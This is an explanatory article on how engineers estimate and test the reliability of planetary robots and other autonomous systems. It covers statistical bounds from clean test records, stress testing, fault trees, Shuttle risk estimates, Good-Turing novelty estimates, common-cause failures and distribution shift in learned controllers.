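The number of rock types is a better sample size than the number of cores for predicting how the drill will handle a new type. If the six types had been a random sample and the drill had handled all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of types it can't handle would be 39%. (This uses the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.) Specialists actually chose the types to be varied and realistic, which probably made them more informative than six random ones, but nobody can say by how much.

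The drill's record on Mars fits a failure rate well above 0.4%. At 0.4%, five crumbled cores would take about 1,200 attempts on average, and Perseverance has made only a few dozen.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Applied to hours instead of trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. To show a rate of one in a billion, engineers would have to run the system without a failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

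Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in 1993 and concluded that nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing a program from the outside. Repairs also make testing harder, because a corrected program is a new program and the old test hours may no longer apply to it.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by working out what a clean record should lead people to believe. Suppose the testers begin with no reason to favour any failure rate λ over another. After t₀ hours without a failure, their belief about λ follows the curve t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance exp(−λt) over this curve gives

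chance of surviving another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Testers can be much more confident than this only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test.

The limit already affects robots on Earth. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

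Planetary robots usually have much looser reliability targets. A space agency might accept a 1% chance of losing a lander. But demonstrating even that level of reliability would take about 300 successful test landings, and engineers cannot stage even one complete Mars landing on Earth.

### Evidence beyond the number of tests

The main reply to these arguments is that engineers know more about a machine than its test results. They know how its parts work, how earlier versions performed and how carefully the team built it. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to combine such knowledge with test results.

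Suppose a design review convinces a team that there is a 90% chance that a landing program has no fatal flaw. The team doesn't know how often a flaw would cause a crash, so it assumes the rate that makes the next landing riskiest. Before any tests, that means a flaw that causes a crash every time, and the risk for the next landing is 10%. After 30 successful simulated landings, the risk is at most about 0.13%. The worst case is now a flaw that causes a crash about 3% of the time, because a flaw that always caused a crash would have shown up in the tests, and one that almost never did would add little risk.

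The rule of three alone would give a bound of about 10% for the same 30 landings. The improvement comes from the review, and the reviewers may have overlooked the same hazard as the testers. If the reviewers should have been only 50% confident, the bound that includes their review rises to 0.9%, about seven times its original value.

Earlier experience can also justify less confidence. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Team Assessing First Mars Sampling Attempt* lists surprises from previous missions. In 2008 the Phoenix lander scooped up soil so sticky that it was hard to move into the instruments, and Curiosity later drilled rocks that were harder and more brittle than expected. Given that history, Perseverance's drill was quite likely to encounter a surprise, however many tests it had passed.

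Engineers can also replace many repetitions with a large safety margin. NASA tested candidate parachutes for Perseverance in three high-altitude flights in 2017 and 2018. Three successes alone would leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. In the last flight, however, the parachute survived a load about 85% higher than expected at Mars, which is good evidence that it would survive a smaller one. ENav's wheel boxes also reduce the need for repetition. As long as the rover's map is right, a wheel is safe if it stays inside a box the software has checked, so testers can concentrate on whether wheels stay inside their boxes when they slip.

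Testing a program and its backup separately does not show how often they will fail together. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together once in 100 million runs if their failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 separately written versions of the same program. Over a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would have to run the two programs together for about 300 million trials to demonstrate the one-in-100-million rate directly, so adding a backup does not avoid the need for a very large number of tests.

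Extremely reliable systems can exist even if Butler and Finelli's argument is right. The computer controls of some airliners have excellent records over many millions of flight hours, but that evidence accumulated after the airliners had begun carrying passengers.

### Checking a simulator against the real robot

Engineers can run a large number of tests in simulation, but every run repeats the errors in the model. To look for these errors, they give a real robot and its simulated copy the same commands and compare what happens. They may use some runs to adjust uncertain values such as friction. They then need to check the model's predictions on other runs, because a model with enough adjustable values can match old data and still fail to predict new results.

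Hasseler, Leake and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of EELS-DARTS, a simulator of JPL's snake robot EELS, with a real crawl across hard synthetic ice in a laboratory. The simulator also models the robot's cameras and laser scanners, so engineers can test the software that interprets the sensor data. The team loaded a scan of a channel in the Athabasca Glacier so a virtual EELS could crawl through realistically shaped terrain. They also used the simulator to tune the robot's controls for field tests.

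A good match on synthetic ice supports predictions for other hard, smooth ice. It is weaker evidence about a glacier's porous surface, where screws that had worked on an ice rink left the robot on its belly. A scan of the glacier does not help much in predicting how the robot will move there, because it records the shape of the ice but not its strength.

Gravity on Enceladus is about 1% of Earth's. A simulator can calculate the robot's weight there, but engineers have little data on how very cold, loose ice grains behave under a turning screw in such low gravity.

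### Searching for failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. If one run in a million fails, testers need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives this as a reason to search for failures instead of sampling at random, especially when a system has a huge number of possible inputs.

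Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most likely way to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error to earn a higher score. The learning software does not control the robot under test. It controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or wheel slips. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

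maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being in E

where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance, and E is the set of failures. In a common version, the score for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and a run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest score goes to the most probable sequence that ends in failure.

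For example, suppose a simulated rover will hit a rock if it slides 30 centimetres sideways. At each step, it has a 1 in 10 chance of sliding 10 centimetres and a 1 in 500 chance of sliding 30 centimetres. The chance of three 10-centimetre slides in a row is 1 in 1,000, so the search should select the single 30-centimetre slide.

The search can be run without knowing how the tested system works internally. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using it to search for the most likely near-collisions in mid-air with a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A variant compares two systems and finds situations in which only one fails. Engineers could use this to check whether a software update has introduced a new weakness.

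Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identify two problems with the basic method. It tends to find failures that no system could have avoided, such as a pedestrian stepping out directly in front of a car, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

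Even a very good search for failures does not give a failure rate. Suppose rover A can fail in 5,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in a million per drive, and rover B can fail in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search would find a more likely failure for B, even though A fails on 0.5% of drives and B on 0.01%. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a rover is safe either, because the software may not have tested the conditions that cause them.

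Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from deliberately difficult tests. Testers make a rare event more common in the simulation and give each resulting failure less weight. If a large slip really occurs in one drive in 1,000 but in half of the simulated drives, each failure that follows such a slip counts as 1/500 of a failure. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha proposed this approach for self-driving cars. The approach works only if testers know how often large slips really occur, which they do not know for an unvisited moon. Neither method can find a hazard that is missing from the simulator, such as a hard crust over powder.

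### Testing the ability to adapt

A robot that can change its behaviour is harder to test than one that cannot. Twenty components with two settings each have more than a million combinations, even before testers consider the order of the changes. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono and colleagues point out that spacecraft fault responses are already too varied to test completely, so engineers test typical and extreme cases instead.

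Ono and colleagues propose testing an adaptive robot's ability to adapt as well as its particular responses. They compare the usual approach to an exam on memorised facts, and the new one to a test of whether a student can learn. They also compare the new approach to pilot exams, in which pilots must show acceptable behaviour within set limits without going through every possible emergency.

An independent group could write test scenarios that the robot's developers never see, such as a jammed joint on soft ground, and score whether the robot recognises the problem and finds a safe action. If the robot handles 27 of 30 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 98%.

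That interval applies only to surprises like those the group thought of, and the drill's test rocks had the same limitation. Hidden tests are still better than tests the developers have seen, because the developers cannot tune the robot to them. The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks, because aviation authorities can compare decades of exam results with what happened later in pilots' careers, and nobody has such a record for adaptive space robots.

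Testers also have to look for adaptations that interfere with each other. For example, one program might let a motor get colder to save power while another makes it work harder to escape from sand. Ono and colleagues suggest using AI to generate difficult scenarios and sort through the results, since large simulation campaigns produce more data than people can review. Engineers would then also have to test the AI that sorts the results.

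### Testing during the mission

On a long mission, some tests can wait until the robot has arrived. Ono and colleagues call this "test-while-you-fly", a variation on the aerospace rule "test as you fly", which means testing in conditions as close as possible to those of the flight.

Perseverance received one major ability this way, an onboard planner that can rearrange activities when a task ends early or the battery has more charge than expected. Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust* that operators had previously used cautious forecasts of resource use, which restricted when the rover could carry out activities. According to JPL (2025), work on the planner began in 2016, but its verification and validation campaign did not begin until October 2021, eight months after landing. The planner entered regular use two years later.

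Operators can also test individual plans before they send them. In December 2025, AI software chose the waypoints for two Perseverance drives. MarsDaily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* reports that engineers first ran the commands on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than half a million variables. The rover then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later. This kind of test can catch commands that are incompatible with the rover's software, but it would miss a hazard such as unmeasured soft sand.

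Trials on the real robot avoid this problem because the ground is real, but each one puts the only robot at risk. To show with 95% confidence that a type of drive has less than a 1% chance of destroying the rover, operators need about 300 drives without a loss. If the risk really is 1%, the rover has only a 5% chance of surviving them. Trials therefore have to begin where a failure would do little damage, such as on short drives over level ground, and get harder in small steps. Ono and colleagues add that validation has to continue throughout the mission, since earlier results may no longer apply once the robot's behaviour or surroundings change.

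Rover operations are slow enough for this, but a planetary flyby is too fast. The Pluto probe New Horizons practised the central part of its flyby in 2013, two years before it arrived. The practice run could reveal conflicts between commands, but not what the spacecraft would meet near Pluto, where it would have only one chance to take its closest pictures.

Landings have the same limitation unless the lander can back away. OSIRIS-REx made two practice descents towards the asteroid Bennu in 2020, the second to a height of about 40 metres, before it touched the surface. The asteroid's weak gravity made it easy to climb away. A lander approaching Mars or the Moon cannot do this, so it cannot practise the whole landing beforehand.

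This makes realistic simulation especially important for landers. ispace ran many simulated landings before its lander crashed on the Moon in 2023. But the company had changed the landing site after a major design review, and later said its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route. That route crossed the crater rim where the software rejected the correct height reading. Orbiters had already mapped the rim, so simulating the new route could have exposed the error before the flight.

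## Can the chance of an unforeseen failure be estimated?

Engineers can roughly estimate how much unforeseen failures add to the total risk, even though they can't list those failures in advance. They look at how often earlier machines failed in ways that the risk calculations had left out, or at how often new kinds of problems still appear. Both methods depend on past conditions, so they become less reliable the more the new environment differs from the old ones.

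### Building a number from a list

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard way to calculate the chance of losing a spacecraft. According to *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, it starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

Engineers often estimate the chance of a failure with a fault tree. They write the unwanted event at the top, such as a rover going silent, and work down to the faults that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the faults below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. Suppose a rover goes silent if it loses power, which has a 0.5% chance, or if both of its radios fail, each of which has a 2% chance. If the faults are independent, the chance that both radios fail is 0.04%, and the chance that the rover goes silent is 1 − 0.995 × 0.9996,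 or about 0.54%.

In failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system. This covers the parts thoroughly, but engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss two faults that are dangerous only together.

For accidents that develop in stages, the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of each later step. For example, a rover might have a 5% chance of losing a wheel motor, a 20% chance that the dragging wheel then traps it in sand, and a 60% chance that its drivers free it. The chance of losing the rover this way is 0.05 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.4%. Analysts repeat this for an "as complete as possible" list of scenarios and combine the results.

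The weak point of a fault tree is its list of causes, which may be incomplete. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that dust covers the first rover's solar panels and cuts off its power. If nobody draws that branch, the fault tree still gives 0.54%, although the true figure is about 3.5%. Better data on the radios would not reveal the error.

According to the second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014), risk models are good for finding combinations of component failures that spread through connections the designers intended, but poor for finding other interactions. The Space Shuttle Challenger, for example, broke up in 1986 after hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket and struck the fuel tank. Columbia broke up in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The tank had no function that involved the wing, so a diagram of the Shuttle's functions would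 not connect them, and testing each separately would not reveal the problem.

### Accidents in which no part breaks

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component is working.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too briefly. Finally, they look for ways each dangerous case could arise.

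Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, shows how this could help. The command to shut down its engines was dangerous while the lander was still in the air, so analysts would ask what could trigger it too early. A false touchdown signal could, so they would look for anything besides the ground that could jolt the legs. According to NASA's list of incidents, the software mistook vibrations from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut down the engines too high up. Investigators had to infer this because the lander sent no data during its descent.

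A fault tree could include the same branch if someone thought of it. The advantage of STPA is that analysts can find the branch by answering the method's questions, without having to start from a broken part. Leveson claims that STPA can reveal, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. That claim is hard to check, because once a team has listed a hazard, nobody knows whether a team using another method would have missed it. In a fair test, several teams would use different methods to analyze the same old design without knowing how it failed.

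STPA also depends on what the analysts know about the environment. Analysts studying InSight's mole would probably have asked what happens if the soil does not grip the casing, but STPA would not have led them to expect a thick crust. STPA can identify a possible failure, but it gives no probability, so it cannot show how much that failure matters.

### Shuttle estimates before and after the accidents

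The Space Shuttle is one of the best tests of risk assessment because analysts estimated its risk repeatedly over nearly 30 years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) collects these estimates.

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
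| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Risk model of some systems and flight phases |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar model, with the parts not integrated |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk models |
| Looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 | Full model, with knowledge of both accidents |

The retrospective figure is about 80 times the higher of the 1982 estimates, but within a factor of three of the 1983 estimate, which relied more on failure data. collectSPACE reports that when the Shuttle began flying, managers were even more optimistic than the 1982 estimates, putting the risk at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

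*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at important points in the programme. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because engineers had not dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents. It could also rise, and Benjamin and colleagues attribute an increase of about 80% to a change in how workers applied the tank's foam.

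The retrospective figures also come from a model. The Shuttle survived its first 24 flights, but if the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of that would have been only 12%. Either NASA was lucky or the figure is somewhat too high. The 1982 estimates are much harder to defend. The Shuttle had two fatal accidents in 135 flights, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 the chance of two or more would have been less than 1%.

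Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the risk an assessment at the time would have missed by removing what engineers had learned from the two accidents and recalculating. Just before the 25th flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given. Most of the difference came from risks that people knew about but underestimated. Engineers knew before the accidents that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the Shuttle. NASA therefore calls the risk that assessments leave out "unknown and underappreciated".

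### An allowance for what the list leaves out

NASA's safety guidance recommends keeping a margin for this missing risk, much as engineers reserve some of a spacecraft's mass for parts that turn out heavier than planned. If the highest acceptable chance of loss is 1% and analysts believe the total risk is five times the known risk, the known risk must be no higher than 0.2%.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large the allowance should be for different projects.

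| Type of project | Missing risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the failure rate has levelled off | 0 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | About 1 |
| New technology under moderate time pressure, or under heavy pressure with safety first | About 2 |
| New technology under heavy time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
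| Extreme time pressure and technology far beyond past experience | Up to 9 |

These ratios rest on little evidence. For 19 types of rocket introduced between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. This shows that new rockets are riskier, but not how much of the extra risk a good assessment would have missed, because most of those programmes never had one. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts got very different initial failure rates from the same data.

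Their evidence from nuclear power is even thinner. They count three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, four times the rate that an American study predicted in 1975. With only three accidents, a 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12.

The allowance is still better than none, but it is harder to justify for a robot on an unfamiliar world than for a rocket. Benjamin and colleagues say that the ratios apply only if the known risk agrees with experience from similar systems, but no similar system has climbed down a vent on Enceladus. NASA's handbook suggests using the ratios from flights to low Earth orbit as a reasonable approximation for other missions.

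Multiplying the known risk also fails when that risk is high. If analysts put the known risk of losing a robot at 25%, multiplying by five gives 125%, which is impossible. They can multiply the underlying failure rate by five instead, which gives a risk of 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The team can learn little from a figure that high except that the result depends on the multiplier.

Rockets also improve as engineers correct the problems that appear in flight. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, but a robot that makes one trip faces the initial risk.

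### Estimating how often new problems will appear

A robot's log of past anomalies contains information about kinds of anomaly that have not yet been recorded. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to use such information, now called the Good-Turing estimate, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate what fraction of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet seen.

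Suppose operators have recorded n anomalies and sorted them into kinds. They pick one at random and imagine that it was the latest to occur. It would have been new to them only if no other entry in the log is of the same kind. If N₁ kinds appear exactly once, this is true of N₁ of the n entries, so

chance that the next anomaly is of a new kind ≈ N₁/n

With 200 anomalies and 30 kinds seen once, the chance is 30/200, or 15%.

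Operators can estimate the chance that an anomaly is of a new kind without guessing how many kinds exist. Let pₖ be the probability that an anomaly is of kind k. The chance that the nth anomaly is of kind k and no earlier one was is pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. The sum of this over all kinds is the chance that the nth anomaly is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n anomalies is the sum of npₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, because the single appearance could come at any of n places in the log. Dividing this expected number by n gives the first sum, whatever the probabilities are.

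The 15% is itself uncertain. If 15 other kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%.

Operators can turn the estimate into a rate. If the robot has an anomaly every 10 days, a new kind will appear about every 67 days. If one new kind in 50 ends the mission, that is one fatal anomaly of a new kind in about 3,300 days. But operators cannot get the one-in-50 figure from the robot's own log, because a robot that is still working has never had a fatal anomaly. They would have to get it from other machines, including those that failed.

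A change of environment is the most serious problem for this method, because the estimate assumes that the next anomaly comes from the same mixture of causes as the earlier ones. Suppose the log comes from a flat plain and the rover then drives into a canyon, where half of the anomalies have causes that do not exist on the plain. The chance that the next anomaly is new becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 58%, but the operators could not tell this from the old log.

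The estimate also depends on how people sort the anomalies. It is 100% if they treat every small difference as a separate kind, because each kind then appears only once, and zero if they put everything under "wheel trouble". Bursts of identical entries also cause errors. A dust storm that adds 40 of them would lower the estimate from 15% to 12.5% without making the rover any better protected against new problems.

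Repairs can raise the chance that the next anomaly is of a new kind. If engineers eliminate the kinds that made up half of all anomalies, that chance doubles to 30%, because new kinds still appear as often as before but there are fewer familiar anomalies.

The method works best when trials are numerous and conditions stay the same. Marcel Böhme applied it in 2018 to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The estimate can help testers decide when to stop. For a rover, it is more useful as a check on operators' confidence. If the log still contains many kinds of failure seen only once, the operators have not yet learned most of what can go wrong, even in the present environment.

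### Why copies protect less than they seem to

Engineers often guard against failures by adding a second unit. If each unit fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers call this kind of calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each unit fails separately 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is

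0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.11%

This is 11 times the figure for independent units. A third copy would reduce it only to about 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable that copy too.

An unexpected environment is this sort of shared cause, like the weak crust that could trap a whole fleet of identical robots. Tests in normal conditions would give a small beta and not reveal the problem.

FUSE, an ultraviolet space telescope, may be an example. According to NASA's incident list, it lost all of its reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. In 2017 the engineers Bill Bialke and Eric Hansell argued that electric charge from solar storms could damage the bearings of such wheels on several spacecraft, and called this a newly discovered branch of the fault tree. If they are right, the spare wheels shared a weakness that the original tree did not include.

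A backup of a different design helps when the two designs have different weaknesses. If it halves the shared fraction in the example, the chance of losing both units falls from 0.11% to about 0.06%, which is still six times the figure for independent units.

The two designs may also depend on the same power supply, software or assumptions. A second altimeter of another type would probably not have saved ispace's lander in 2023, because the software rule that rejected the first altimeter's correct reading would have applied to the second altimeter too. Engineers therefore need to look for these shared dependencies before they lower their estimate of the chance of failure because of a diverse backup.

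### Estimating the odds under an ice shelf

After Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, British engineers wanted to send its successor, Autosub3, under another. They had little direct evidence about the risk because most of the vehicle's previous missions had been in open water, where it could float to the surface after a fault and be recovered by ship. Under hundreds of metres of ice, the same fault could mean losing the vehicle.

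In a 2010 study, Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor combined Autosub3's history with expert judgement. They gave eight specialists a list of 63 faults and incidents and asked how likely each was to cause the loss of the vehicle. They then used the answers in a Kaplan-Meier curve, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how many patients survive for a given time, but with distance in place of time.

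In a simplified example, suppose 40 missions covered at least 10 kilometres and one had a fault at that distance. If the experts think the fault would have a 20% chance of destroying the vehicle under ice, it counts as a fifth of a loss and multiplies the survival estimate by a factor of 1 − 0.2/40, or 0.995. If the same fault occurred at 100 kilometres, a distance only five missions reached, the factor would be 1 − 0.2/5, or 0.96. Multiplying the factors for all the faults up to some distance gives the chance of surviving that far.

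Engineers can also use the curve to plan a trial run. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of surviving 10 kilometres, 83% for 50 kilometres and 82% for 60. A vehicle that starts under the ice immediately has an 83% chance of completing a 50-kilometre mission. If it first completes 10 kilometres in open water, its chance of completing the next 50 under the ice is 0.82/0.90, or 91%, because the early faults would have shown up where the crew could recover the vehicle.

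In 2009 Autosub3 returned safely from six missions under the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier, covering about 510 kilometres. These missions were a weak test of the forecast, because six safe returns are compatible with a loss rate of up to 39% per mission (the 95% confidence limit from the exact version of the rule of three).

The method handles one part of the problem well, since experts estimate what faults seen in a familiar environment would do in a harsher one. But they judged only faults that had already happened, so their estimates leave out any problem that occurs only under ice. Averaging their answers can also hide disagreement. If half of the experts give a fault a 5% chance of destroying the vehicle and half give it 40%, the average is about 23%, an estimate none of them gave.

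### Should engineers use probabilities at all?

NASA once resisted calculating the probability of failure. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, saying "Statistics don't count for anything", and argues that this attitude contributed to the accident. Without numerical estimates, managers had little to weigh against a run of successful flights. But the estimates from 1982 would also have reassured them. The Shuttle's history supports using failure data with an allowance for omissions more than it supports relying on whatever probability someone provides.

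Critics argue that a made-up probability is worse than none, because people forget that it was made up. Engineers can instead require a robot to withstand conditions worse than any they expect. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is a method for choosing a design without naming a worst case. Engineers start with their best estimate and ask how wrong it could be before each design fails to meet a requirement. They then prefer the design that tolerates the largest error.

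For example, suppose two rovers have to cross a field of sand, and the best estimate of wheel slip is 10%. At u percent slip, rover A uses 200 + 10u units of energy and rover B uses 300 + 4u, so at 10% slip A needs 300 units and B needs 340. With a 400-unit battery, A can cross if slip is at most 20%, and B can cross if it is at most 25%. Under info-gap theory, B is the better choice because it tolerates an error of 15 percentage points instead of 10. With a 350-unit battery, A is the better choice because it tolerates an error of 5 points and B tolerates 2.5.

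This is useful because it separates two questions that engineers often confuse, namely which design performs best if their estimate is right and which still works if it is wrong. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that info-gap theory is a form of Wald's maximin and that it searches only around the initial estimate. If the real slip is 60%, both rovers fail, despite B's larger tolerance. The objection is strongest when the best estimate may be poor, which is when people recommend the theory. It applies to InSight's mole, whose designers could have allowed for large deviations from loose sand and still not have accounted for a thick crust.

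Ordinary safety margins have a similar limit. They protect against more of something engineers have already thought about, such as a heavier load or a colder night. A margin that is easy to add needs no probability to justify it, but probabilities become hard to avoid when the robot's mass limit rules out including every margin. A team that can add either a stronger wheel or a second radio, but not both, has to decide which failure is more likely. It is better to state that judgement as a range that others can challenge than to leave it implicit.

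### How carmakers deal with unknown scenarios

Makers of automated cars face the same problem in a setting where data are plentiful. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. An automatic brake might respond to a picture of a person on the back of a bus, for instance, or a camera might miss a pedestrian against a low Sun. (A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics.)

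ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Carmakers have to reduce known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road trials and simulations with unusual combinations of conditions. Engineers can then work on the scenarios they find.

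The standard requires carmakers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to prove that no unknown hazards remain. They set a target, such as a distance the car must drive without a certain kind of dangerous behaviour. If they accept one such event per million kilometres, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without one. They also have to keep monitoring cars after sale, because customers will drive in conditions that the trials missed.

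This approach is more honest than treating the list of hazards as complete, but 3 million kilometres of driving in a desert city provide little evidence about how a car will perform on an icy mountain road. Carmakers can correct this by testing the car on icy roads before selling it in places that have them, and by updating the whole fleet when one car meets something new. The operators of a single robot on another world can also update its software, but only if the robot survives its first encounter with the new hazard.

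## How do learned controllers behave outside their training conditions?

Learned controllers usually perform worse outside their training conditions, but how much worse depends on what has changed. In one simulated test, a robot arm's controller succeeded on 89% of tasks under familiar conditions. New lighting lowered that figure by less than 2 percentage points, but moving the camera lowered it to 10%.

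A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. A robot on an unvisited world will almost certainly face one, because nobody can record training data there before the robot arrives.

### Training by example or by trial and error

A learned controller is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. It turns sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, into motor commands. Training adjusts the numbers until the commands are good.

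In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Training then adjusts a neural network until it responds to each recorded reading with nearly the same command the person gave. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, used about 1,700 hours of such recordings.

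Reinforcement learning trains a controller using a score, so it doesn't need examples of correct commands. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) used it to train racing drones to fly through seven gates. A simulated drone gained a point for every metre it moved closer to the next gate, lost a little for turning fast, and lost 10 points for a crash. Training made the controller more likely to give commands that led to high scores. The team ran 100 simulated drones at once for a total of 100 million steps, each a hundredth of a second long. That is about 12 days of flying, with far more crashes than anyone could afford with real drones.

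### Where the shift comes from

Changes in appearance, such as those caused by a low Sun or a dusty lens, alter the network's input images. New objects also alter the images and may need a different grip. Other shifts change what happens after a command but not the images.

Contact with the ground is a common source of trouble. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid robot's controller had learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no problems in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The researchers fixed this by adding rough ground to the simulation, which exposed the controller to many more landing angles.

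Wear changes a robot gradually, as does a draining battery. Ferede and colleagues flew each drone controller three times as the battery ran down, and one controller's average speed fell only from 7.13 to 7.05 metres per second. Other controllers are more sensitive. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that small errors in motor calibration, or slight delays, caused large failures in the models it compared against.

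A robot can also create a shift through its own mistakes, even if nothing around it has changed.

### How small errors grow

A person who demonstrates a task well rarely makes a serious mistake, so recorded demonstrations contain few examples of how to correct one. If the robot drifts slightly off course, it receives sensor readings unlike those in its training data. Its next command is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further off course.

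Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step. If it recovers immediately, it will make one wrong step on average in a task of 1,000 steps. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is also wrong. The average number of wrong steps in a task of T steps is then the sum, over t from 1 to T, of

1 − 0.999ᵗ

which is the chance that an error has occurred by step t. The sum is about 5 for a 100-step task and about 368 for a 1,000-step task. Making the task 10 times longer therefore produces about 75 times as many wrong steps.

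When a robot learns to move by imitating recordings, its errors can grow in size as well as number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitating controller's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. If an error grows by 5% at each step, 1 millimetre becomes about 1 centimetre after 50 steps and 13 centimetres after 100. The paper also shows that, for inherently unstable systems, no method relying only on a fixed set of recordings can avoid this growth in general.

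*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also shows that plain imitation can avoid this growth in error if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. For example, a teacher might deliberately start some demonstrations with the arm in a bad position.

Another remedy, DAgger, collects the missing examples directly. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), engineers run the trained controller and ask an expert what it should have done in the states it reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the controller and repeat the process. This works best when the expert and the robot are in the same laboratory.

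Many controllers also plan several movements at once, so they make fewer decisions that could go wrong. The Toyota controllers carried out eight planned steps, about 0.8 seconds of movement, before planning again. But if an object slips in the meantime, the robot reacts late.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because the controller makes its own mistakes during training and is rewarded for recovering. But the controller practises only the recoveries that work in the simulator.

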